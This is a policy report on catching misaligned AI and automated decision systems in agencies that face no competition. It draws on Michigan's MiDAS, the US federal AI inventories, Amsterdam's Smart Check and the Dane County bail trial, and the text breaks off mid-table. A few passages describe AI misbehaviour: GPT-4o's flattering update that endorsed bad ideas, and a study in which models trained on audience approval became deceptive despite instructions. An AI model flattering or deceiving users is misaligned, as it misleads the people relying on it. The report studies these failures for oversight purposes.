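# Catching misaligned AI deployments in institutions that face no competitive feedback

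## Why a badly aligned AI system can persist in an institution without competitors

Governments use AI systems to screen benefit claims, advise judges and plan military operations. A *misaligned deployment* is an AI system in use whose behaviour serves something other than the institution's lawful purpose. The fault may lie in the model, in the target someone gave it, or in how staff use it. A company that runs such a system can lose customers and investigate why. Benefits agencies, courts and armies are *monopoly institutions*, meaning bodies whose clients cannot take their case to a competitor. They have no loss of customers to warn them, so a misaligned system can stay in place for years.

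Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran a badly aligned system for 22 months. Between 1 October 2013 and 7 August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) ruled on fraud without human backup, on claims that went back as far as 2007, Government Technology reported. MiDAS took over decisions that officials used to make and failed in ways that a trained model can also fail, although some readers would not call it AI because it applied fixed rules and learned nothing from data.

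The rules were crude. According to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), MiDAS flagged any discrepancy in a claimant's data as fraud, however minor, and the claimant had ten days to respond. It also averaged people's income instead of looking at individual pay cheques. Take a worker who earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging puts $500 of wages in every week, so the worker seems to have hidden income for the whole period of the claim. (Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on the same kind of averaging.)

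*Automated Stategraft*, a case study by Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, describes a penalty of 400% on top of repayment, so someone who had drawn $10,000 owed $50,000 plus interest. The agency sent many notices to old addresses and treated a ruling as final if no appeal came within 30 days. Even a prompt appeal might not stop collection. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes one such case. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested in time. The agency seized his tax refund the following June, then declared in September that its rulings against him were "null and void".

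Most accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93% but disagree about its source, which was the state's own review of computer-decided fraud cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) confirms that the agency reviewed those cases itself in 2016. The Associated Press (2017) reported that, of about 53,600 cases, reviewers had looked at 22,427, upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965. Michigan Advance and WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* instead credit the 93% figure to the state's Auditor General. But the Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) came out in February 2016, ten months before that figure reached the press, and is best known for finding that judges affirmed computer-determined fraud in only 8% of appeals.

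That was a first batch. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the complete tally, covering 49,910 people accused of fraud over the whole period. Reviewers re-examined 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85% of those fraud findings. An investigator had also taken part in the other 22,589, and reviewers reversed 44% of those. In total, they reversed roughly 44,000 findings, or 70%. So 85% is the better figure for rulings by computer alone, and Kohl is mistaken in applying 93% to all of the more than 60,000 determinations.

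The agency said that in most of the reversed MiDAS fraud findings, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone, so a reversal often did not mean that the claimant owed nothing.

### Three levels of misalignment

A system can serve the wrong purpose because of tendencies the model acquired in training. For example, a chatbot agrees with its user's false belief because people rated agreeable answers highly during training.

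The model may instead do exactly what someone asked, when the request was a poor stand-in for the real purpose. Such a stand-in is usually called a *proxy target*. For example, an agency might tune a tool to cut its official error rate, which doesn't count wrongful refusals.

Or staff may use a sound model badly. Example: managers punish employees who depart from what was meant to be an estimate.

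The second example is close to a live case in Michigan, where the health department now uses an AI case reader, built on Google's Vertex AI platform, to check food-aid cases before it pays. Under a federal law, H.R. 1, states must cover part of the cost of food aid according to their payment error rate. Michigan Advance, citing the Brookings Institution, notes that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as an error. Nothing published suggests that the tool has turned eligible people away, and the department says that its staff make every decision. But if it did turn them away, the payment error rate, which the state has most reason to watch, would not get worse.

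In the *Barrows Complaint* (2023), patients allege that the insurer Humana set targets to keep stays in care facilities within 1% of the length projected by a model called nH Predict, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. No court has found these allegations true. If they are true, an accurate model would not have helped much, since patients differ from the average and staff could not say so.

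The distinction matters because investigators must search each level differently. Testing the model in a laboratory can expose a bad disposition but reveals nothing about a disciplinary policy. MiDAS had essentially no dispositions. Its faults were that it used data discrepancies as a proxy for intent to defraud and that managers let its output take effect without human review.

### How competition would correct the fault

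Suppose a private insurer had run MiDAS. Customers it falsely accused would cancel their policies and warn their friends. Revenue would fall, managers would ask why, and eventually someone would trace the loss to the software. This correction happens only if customers notice the harm and can go elsewhere, the firm loses money its managers care about when they leave, and the managers can work out why they left.

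In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named the two responses to bad service *exit* (leaving) and *voice* (complaining), and the terms are now standard. He had been puzzled that Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly even as it lost freight to lorries. The shippers with the most reason to complain had switched to lorries, so the railway lost the customers whose voice might have led it to improve. Their exit did not lead it to improve either, because the public treasury covered the lost revenue.

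The first gap in a benefits agency is that claimants cannot go elsewhere. A laid-off worker in Michigan has only one unemployment programme to claim from. The worker can give up, but that saves the agency money. A manager who watched only revenue would have called MiDAS a success, because Michigan's accounts improved as the false accusations mounted. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the fund that receives penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature had just taken $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

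Criminal defendants do not choose their court, and its budget does not depend on whether they are satisfied. Complaints about courts also carry little information, because somebody loses every contested case and many losers feel wronged. If a risk-scoring tool misleads judges, complaints from the people it harms are hard to distinguish from the rest.

Armies have competitors, and war is a harsher test than any market, but it is rare. An army may use a targeting or planning system for years before a war tests it. The people a faulty system then kills or injures are often civilians abroad, who were never the army's clients and have few ways to report an error to it.

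*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) describes the same contrast in terms of incentives. Companies face "the adapt-or-die pressure of market forces", while officials take a risk whenever they try something new and gain little when performance improves. Vaintrob worries that the US government will adopt AI too slowly, but the same incentives ought to slow the removal of a bad system, and Michigan's record fits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud rulings in August 2015 but kept the platform. It signed a contract to replace the platform only in April 2023 (*New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing*, 2023), and its *MiUI Unemployment Update* still listed the benefits half of the new system as due later in 2026.

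Competition among AI vendors does not fill the gap, because the vendors' customer is the agency, and the people whom the system judges have no part in the purchase. If the agency wants more fraud findings or lower costs, vendors will compete to supply them. Kohl quotes a MiDAS vendor as saying that the system worked as the state intended, and adds that MiDAS became the foundation for commercial software offered to other states. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the accused claimants, described the companies' goal to Michigan Advance as "save us as much money as possible". Vendor competition could work in the claimants' favour if agencies first measured wrongful accusations and then used the results to choose systems.

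### Markets reward some kinds of misalignment

This account may overstate how well markets correct bad systems. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users and endorsed plainly bad ideas. By the company's account, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who tried the new version before launch liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the user numbers looked good. Three days after the launch it began to withdraw the update, amid public complaints and ridicule. The faulty version had done well on the commercial measure, and it was corrected mostly because people complained, not because customers left. Still, the correction began within three days, compared with 22 months for MiDAS. It helped that millions of people could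 see the same flattery at once and compare notes, whereas MiDAS's targets were notified individually by letter, and some never received one.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested whether competition makes language models deceptive. They trained models to win over simulated audiences in sales, election campaigns and social media. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were also language models, and the simulated shoppers never found out whether a product worked, so the experiment leaves out the disappointment through which a real market might punish deception. It is therefore good evidence that competition can produce misalignment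 but only weak evidence about how long the misalignment would last.

Competition rarely punishes health insurers for wrongly denying care. In the *Lokken Amended Complaint* (2024), patients allege that UnitedHealth used an AI model to cut short their care after hospital stays, counting on only about 0.2% of policyholders to appeal a denial. The company denies that the tool decides coverage. Its members can, in principle, change insurer, but their position is much like that of a benefits claimant. They choose a plan before they need this kind of care and are old and ill when the denial comes, while healthy members never see it.

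Competition therefore corrects the faults that paying customers can see, dislike and act on in time. Many misaligned deployments have other kinds of faults, so private firms that run them need much the same checks as an agency. An institution without competitors is worse off because it lacks even the partial signal that competition provides.

### What elections, budgets, courts and the press miss

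Public bodies have feedback signals of their own, and nearly all of them eventually bore on MiDAS, but they came late. Michigan re-elected its governor, Rick Snyder, in November 2014, when the system had been running for 13 months. The number of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and automatic rulings continued for another four months. The press may have done the most to end them. Kohl quotes the vendor as saying that officials suggested switching them off only when the matter became "a big enough issue in the papers".

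Correcting past cases took even longer. Michigan Public (2016) reported that in May 2016 the governor's office was maintaining that state law barred it from reviewing cases more than a year old. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, replied that the US Department of Labor had told him otherwise. WDET reported that the federal government could withhold $100 million unless Michigan re-examined the cases. This gave the state a financial reason to correct its errors, after years in which penalty income had encouraged the opposite. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that made binding the practice the agency had followed since August 2015. In July 2022, almost seven years after the rulings stopped, the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages.

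These signals also lack detail. A vote for governor reflects views on schools, roads and taxes all at once, so it can't show what voters think of income averaging. A long queue of appeals might be due to faulty software, a recession or too few judges. Even the rulings on appeals gave little detail. The Associated Press reported that 64% of the appeals over computer-determined fraud ended in dismissal, which frees the claimant without examining what caused the error. In a separate federal suit against MiDAS's vendors and several officials, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan declined, in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, to let five claimants represent everyone in their position, and a court learns less about a system from five people's cases than from thousands. Press reports didn't settle whether the automatic rulings had ended, either. In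 May 2016 the state said that a person had reviewed every flag since the previous August, but John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, said that automatic rulings were continuing.

The worst gap is that most accusations never reached a judge. Claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period through appeals and never appealed another 62,784, so a judge heard about 7%. Later reversals show that failing to appeal did not mean accepting the ruling. Teddy Broe, a plaintiff alongside Bauserman, did not protest at first because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. He learned too late of a debt of more than $8,000, lost his tax refunds in May 2015, and won a ruling in his favour by November.

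Reporters and judges also need to know that a system exists. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithms, and only 28 have independent oversight bodies. Where a country has neither, a claimant may not know that software made the decision, and so may have no reason to suspect that thousands of others received the same one.

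### Ground truth and the two kinds of error

Any substitute for the market signal has to start from *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer in a case, established independently of the AI system. An investigator can use it to sort the system's mistakes into *false positives*, which are cases it flagged but should not have, and *false negatives*, which are cases it should have flagged but missed.

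The table covers 10,000 hypothetical claims, 200 of them fraudulent. The system catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent in fact | Honest in fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the claim | 160 | 490 (false positives) | 650 |
| System lets it pass | 40 (false negatives) | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 94.7% accurate, because it gets 9,470 of the 10,000 claims right, while a claimants' lawyer could truthfully say that 75% of its accusations are false, since 490 of the 650 flags fall on honest people. The first figure is a share of all claims and the second is a share of accusations. Fraud is rare, as the law professor Michele Gilman pointed out to Michigan Advance, so even a small error rate among honest claimants produces more false accusations than true ones.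 Overall accuracy is close to useless here because a program that never flagged anybody would score 98%. The 93% and 85% figures for MiDAS are the share of accusations that reviewers overturned, not the share of all claims that MiDAS got wrong.

Ground truth is harder to establish than the table suggests. In Michigan, the agency's staff re-decided its own cases, so their answers were independent of the software but not of the institution. The answer also depends on the evidence available. The agency noted that claimants often bring facts to a hearing that it had never seen, so a reviewer with only the original file may uphold a ruling that a judge would reverse. The answer depends on the question too. Many of MiDAS's flags were right about overpayment, but most were wrong about fraud, which is what the penalty punished.

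The two kinds of error also differ in whether anyone reports them. Some of the 490 honest people will protest, about 36 if they do so at the rate of the MiDAS claimants. The other 454 would pay or never open the letter. None of the 40 undetected fraudsters will write in. Sometimes a decision also prevents anyone from learning whether it was right, a problem known as *selective labels*. For example, a court that detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble. An agency that rechecks only its accusations can therefore measure its false accusations but not the fraud it missed. Michigan's reviewers rechecked more than 60,000 fraud findings, and their published tally has no figure for the fraud that MiDAS missed.

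## Listing the systems in use and stating what each is for

Michigan could reopen its fraud cases because it knew MiDAS existed and its files showed which cases the computer had decided alone. Without those files, nobody could have compared these cases with the ones an investigator took part in. Anyone who wants to check an AI system needs similar records: a list of the systems in use, a written objective for each, and logs of the decisions it was used in.

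An auditor cannot ask for the test results of a system that is not on any list. If a reviewer finds that most of a tool's fraud flags fell on honest people, and the tool has no written objective, the agency can reply that the flags were only meant to prompt a second look, and nobody can show otherwise. A reviewer who draws 500 decisions at random can count the wrong ones, but needs logs to trace them to the software. For each case, the logs must show what the software recommended, which version was running and whether the official saw the output before deciding.

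### A bad objective and a good one

Suppose an agency buys a tool to screen benefit claims for fraud and states its purpose as "reduce improper payments and improve efficiency". The obvious measure of success is the value of the payments the tool stops, but flagging more honest claimants would also raise that figure. The hypothetical tool described earlier flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones out of 10,000. If the agency withholds $3,000 on each flagged claim, it can report savings of $1.95 million, although $1.47 million of that belonged to honest claimants.

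The table sets that objective beside a better one. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| | Bad objective | Good objective |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce improper payments and improve efficiency | Pick out claims that probably contain a deliberate false statement, so that an investigator can check them before payment |
| Measure of success | Value of payments stopped | The tool flags at least 70% of fraudulent claims |
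| Measure of harm | None | The tool flags at most 1% of honest claims |
| Source of the figures | The tool's own flags | Investigators decide a random sample of all claims without seeing the flags |
| Limit on use | None | A flag can start an inquiry but cannot justify a penalty |
| Stop rule (a result, fixed in advance, at which the agency pauses or withdraws the tool) | None | More than 2% of honest claims flagged in any quarter |
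| Verdict on the hypothetical tool | Success: $1.95 million saved | Withdraw: it catches 80% of fraud but flags 5% of honest claims |

The agency needs to measure both success and harm, because a tool would pass the success test if it flagged everybody and the harm test if it flagged nobody.

### What the US government requires of its own agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires most federal agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. The requirement comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo usually cited by its number, M-25-21. The memo also requires agencies to follow seven minimum practices for *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Uses presumed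 to be high-impact include detecting benefit fraud, assessing the risk that a defendant poses and screening applicants for federal jobs.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where it has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for the results expected in the real world; if it cannot see the code, query the system or have the vendor run test data | It designs the tests |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, likely effects and costs, with a review by a colleague who did not help develop the system | It may support the purpose with "qualitative analysis" instead of metrics |
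| Monitoring | Keep testing, and have people review the system periodically | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who operate the system | It sets the frequency |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable, and include a fail-safe that limits serious harm | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeal | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
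| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | "Where appropriate" |

An agency could satisfy the second practice even with the bad objective above, because it must describe possible effects on privacy and civil rights but need not set a figure for harm.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices or safely stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

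The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, and its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. MiDAS was that kind of software, so the memo's safeguards would not have applied to it even if a federal agency had run it. An investigator should therefore ask for a list of all automated decision systems, whether or not the agency calls them AI.

### What happened at the deadline

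For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the news outlet FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the April deadline. The Department of Labor said it had put every practice in place and had paused or dropped whatever fell short. Its inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment.

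Other assurances did not match the inventories. NASA said that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still under development and that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's entries for its two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither answered FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory.

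Two agencies relabeled AI systems as not high-impact. The Energy Department's April inventory did this for two deployed uses it had previously listed as high-impact, both Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relabeled an AI records management system, while its one remaining deployed high-impact use still fell short of the requirements. These changes may have been correct, since an office assistant or a filing system is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the new label removed the duty to follow all seven practices, and the agencies that chose it would otherwise have had to do that work themselves.

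### How relabelling removes the safeguards

Relabelling an AI use as not high-impact is easier than getting a waiver. A waiver exempts a use from named practices and requires a risk assessment and yearly renewal. To remove a use from the high-impact category altogether, an official sends a written finding that it does not meet the definition to the chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI adoption. Agencies seem to prefer relabelling. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found no approved waiver in about 20 agency compliance plans, and the April survey found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The government-wide inventory for 2025 contains 110 uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

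Most of the risky systems kept their label. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched entries between the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 uses stayed in the strict category, 32 left it and eight joined. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and in more than half of the 32 cases the stated reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The label does not guarantee safeguards either, as more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about them.

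Departments can interpret the definition of "high impact" very differently. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services applies the label to just two of its nearly 450 uses, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs. One unlabelled tool, still in development, would "do the first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for health-care scholarships. A low first score could end an application, no matter who signs the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

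Official advice has since moved the other way. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work provides a separate justification for the decision. That is a fair reading if the review is real. But under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and agencies may not have the staff for real reviews. In October, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that view from an IT official at the Agriculture Department. Logs of how long officials spend on each file and how often they depart from the recommendation would help settle whether the reviews are real. If officials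 spend a few seconds on each file and almost always agree with the recommendation, that would suggest the AI is making the decision.

Homeland Security published its overdue inventory update in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department filled in most of the missing safeguard information for its more than 50 high-impact uses and reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact. But its border agency downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had published. Its immigration enforcement agency moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard information too. M-25-21 requires a public justification for each downgrade. Outsiders spotted these changes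 only by comparing the new inventory with the January version, so an investigator should save every version.

An agency that classifies its own systems can thus avoid the safeguards by changing a label, so somebody outside the programme needs the power to challenge that label. The Small Business Administration's inspector general, who works inside the agency and can publish findings but not order changes, challenged one in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers maintained that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was not high-impact, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". The inspector general disagreed. The agency accepted a recommendation to develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses, but this does not by itself change the pilot's label.

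### Uses that no list or log captures

That pilot was missing from the agency's inventory but appeared in federal contracting documents as a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir, so purchase records are a good place to look for unlisted systems. The agency had left a system unlisted before. It had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud since at least 2021 but published no inventory until spring 2026, FedScoop reported, citing a review by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office. News reports can also reveal systems before inventories do. Immigration officers began using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches faces and fingerprints against government records, in May 2025. The news site 404 Media revealed it before Homeland Security listed it, FedScoop noted.

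General-purpose chatbots are harder to trace. An OMB official said that by the end of 2025, more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one to 10,000 or more employees. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI in consolidated form because listing every use would be impracticable. This is reasonable when staff use a chatbot to tidy up emails, but a caseworker can use the same chatbot to summarise a claimant's file, and a mistake in that summary can decide the claim.

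The logs may be missing as well. M-25-21 calls for traceability only "where possible". In August 2026 the National Archives advised that AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside recordkeeping rules (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). A caseworker could easily regard an AI summary as a convenience. The guidance also sets no "one size fits all" approach to preserving AI material (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*). An agency can close this gap by requiring staff to save any AI output they consult while deciding a case.

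### What vendors leave out

Agencies buy many of their systems, so much of the information for these records has to come from vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 mostly state and local public bodies in the US, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open questions and publishes the answers in a searchable registry. Unlike a federal inventory, in which an agency lists its uses of AI, the registry lists products as their vendors describe them. An investigator can learn from it what a vendor promised, but not which agency uses the product or on whom.

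Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and spent over 20 hours interviewing vendors and public employees for *Disclosure or Marketing?*. Vendors were best at describing what their product was for. Twenty-two of the 39 sheets received the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. When vendors did give figures, the figures often described a benefit to the buyer, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which does not show whether the reports were accurate.

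A vendor that leaves an answer blank may still have run tests. Vendors told the researchers that public records laws could let competitors obtain anything they wrote. Many also build on another company's model and do not know what went into it.

Buyers accept answers with little detail partly because they lack the expertise to judge more detailed ones. Some also care more about whether a product solves their problem than about how it works. The coalition mainly checks sheets for completeness rather than accuracy. Other buyers see the sheet as the start of a long relationship with the vendor and expect to learn more by asking. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked closely with the coalition, think the sheet is best used this way and advise against relying on it to judge quality. An agency needs results on its own cases to judge quality. It can write its measures of success and harm into the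 contract and make payment depend on a test against them, which doesn't require the vendor to reveal how the product works.

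## Piloting against current practice before rollout

An agency learns little from a tool's results on its own cases unless it can compare them with something. Suppose half of a tool's fraud flags are right. The tool is an improvement if the caseworkers it would replace are right a third of the time, but it is worse if they are right two thirds of the time. A pilot therefore needs a *control group* of comparable cases handled in the existing way. For an institution without competitors, the control group partly makes up for their absence by showing what clients would have received without the system.

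### The steps, in order

The agency first writes down which outcomes it will measure, how many cases it needs, what result would justify a rollout and what result would end the pilot. If it waits until the data are in, it can pick whichever outcome looks best. On 20 unrelated measures, each tested at the usual 5% level, a system that changes nothing has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of showing a "significant" difference on at least one. Repeated checking also raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. If the agency checks one outcome five times during a pilot and stops at the first significant difference, that risk is about 14% instead of 5%. The added risk may be acceptable for catching harm early, but not for declaring success early.

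The next step is *shadow mode*, in which the system runs on real cases while staff decide as usual without seeing its output. Investigators then check a sample of the cases, including some that neither the system nor the staff flagged, without knowing who flagged what. Nearly every system should start this way, especially one whose errors could deprive people of income or liberty. But shadow mode cannot show what officials will do with the output, such as whether they will ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

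An agency can compare the system with current practice by randomly choosing the cases in which officials see its output and having them handle the rest as before. Randomizing individual cases gives the most precise answer, and it works when officials can handle both kinds of case without carrying lessons from one to the other. If the system changes how officials work in general, the agency should randomize whole offices instead.

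If a system passes its pilot, the agency can use a staggered rollout, introducing it to offices in random order and comparing those that have it with those still waiting. This suits an agency that could not train everyone at once anyway. The control group shrinks as offices adopt the system and disappears once they all have it, so harms that appear late are easier to see if a few offices keep the old process for longer.

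### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care than most governments but still lost its control group when it most needed one. Caseworkers there check welfare applications for irregularities and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, no bias against vulnerable groups and better results than its caseworkers. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

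The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets people see how much each input adds to a prediction. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and any application that scored above 0.56 counted as worth investigating.

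The first test, in May 2022, was effectively shadow mode. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which is based on tests the city ran for the journalists, puts that share at 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women.

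A different measure would have suggested that the model treated Dutch applicants worse, since 39.6% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33.3% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. But the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and only 35% of Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. An agency that has not chosen a measure beforehand can report whichever result it prefers.

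The city also ran its bias test on its own caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers' errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern.

The team reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among people whose applications had been in order, it did the opposite. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

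The city then ran the model live from June to August 2023, screening all of the nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and its flags had real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations became more frequent, but the share that found a problem barely changed. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

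The model probably flagged too many people because of its training data. More than half of the past investigations in the data had found something, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice, so a model trained on it would overestimate how common wrongdoing is. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The reweighted model was in effect a new model, and a second shadow run on fresh applications might have revealed the reversal before it affected anyone.

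### What the missing control group cost

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center, however, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, suggests how both accounts could be partly true. It describes a plan in which an enforcement officer checked every application the model flagged, while other staff processed the rest and could still refer one for investigation.

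Such checks show whether a flag was right, but not which applications a caseworker without the model would have flagged in the same months. The live model's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' errors had in the earlier test. Amsterdam therefore dropped the model for its bias and returned to a process biased in the same direction, without knowing which was worse. The city could have compared the two if it had randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers working without the model.

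The city deserves credit for stopping the pilot within months, after the model failed on both of the city's stated criteria, fairness and performance. The register is less helpful to an investigator. Its entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists as an advantage that the model identifies applications worth investigating better than a staff member can.

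### How a decision can hide its own errors

Amsterdam's training data covered only people whom somebody had chosen to investigate, so nobody knew what investigating the others would have found. This is the selective labels problem described earlier. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that it also arises in lending, admissions, healthcare and criminal justice. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

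Courts face an extreme form of this problem. A judge who locked up every defendant would appear to make no mistakes, because there would be no released defendants to commit crimes. A risk score that pushed judges towards detention would look good for the same reason. Comparing crime among released defendants before and after the score was introduced therefore doesn't show whether it improved decisions.

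### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided the problem by randomly choosing which hearings would use a risk assessment. Soon after an arrest, a judge there chooses between a *signature bond*, which requires no payment for release, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge made the decision in every hearing but received the scores and recommendation in only a randomly chosen half.

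*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The judge had a score in 948 of these hearings and none in the other 943. The score influenced the judge, whose decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time without it and 75.5% with it, a rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

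It is harder to tell whether the score made the decisions better. Court records show when someone was wrongly released and committed a new crime, but no record can show when cash bail was set for someone who would have behaved well without it. The error rate is therefore unknown with or without the score.

The difference between the two error rates can still be worked out. Because a lottery assigned the hearings, the share of people who would behave well if released is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of those people either got a signature bond and behaved well, or got cash bail needlessly:

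share who would behave well = share released who behaved well + share given cash bail needlessly

The left-hand side is equal in the two groups, so if the score raises the first term on the right, it must lower the second by the same amount. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Per 1,000 hearings | Without score | With score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, behaved well | 600 | 610 | +10 |
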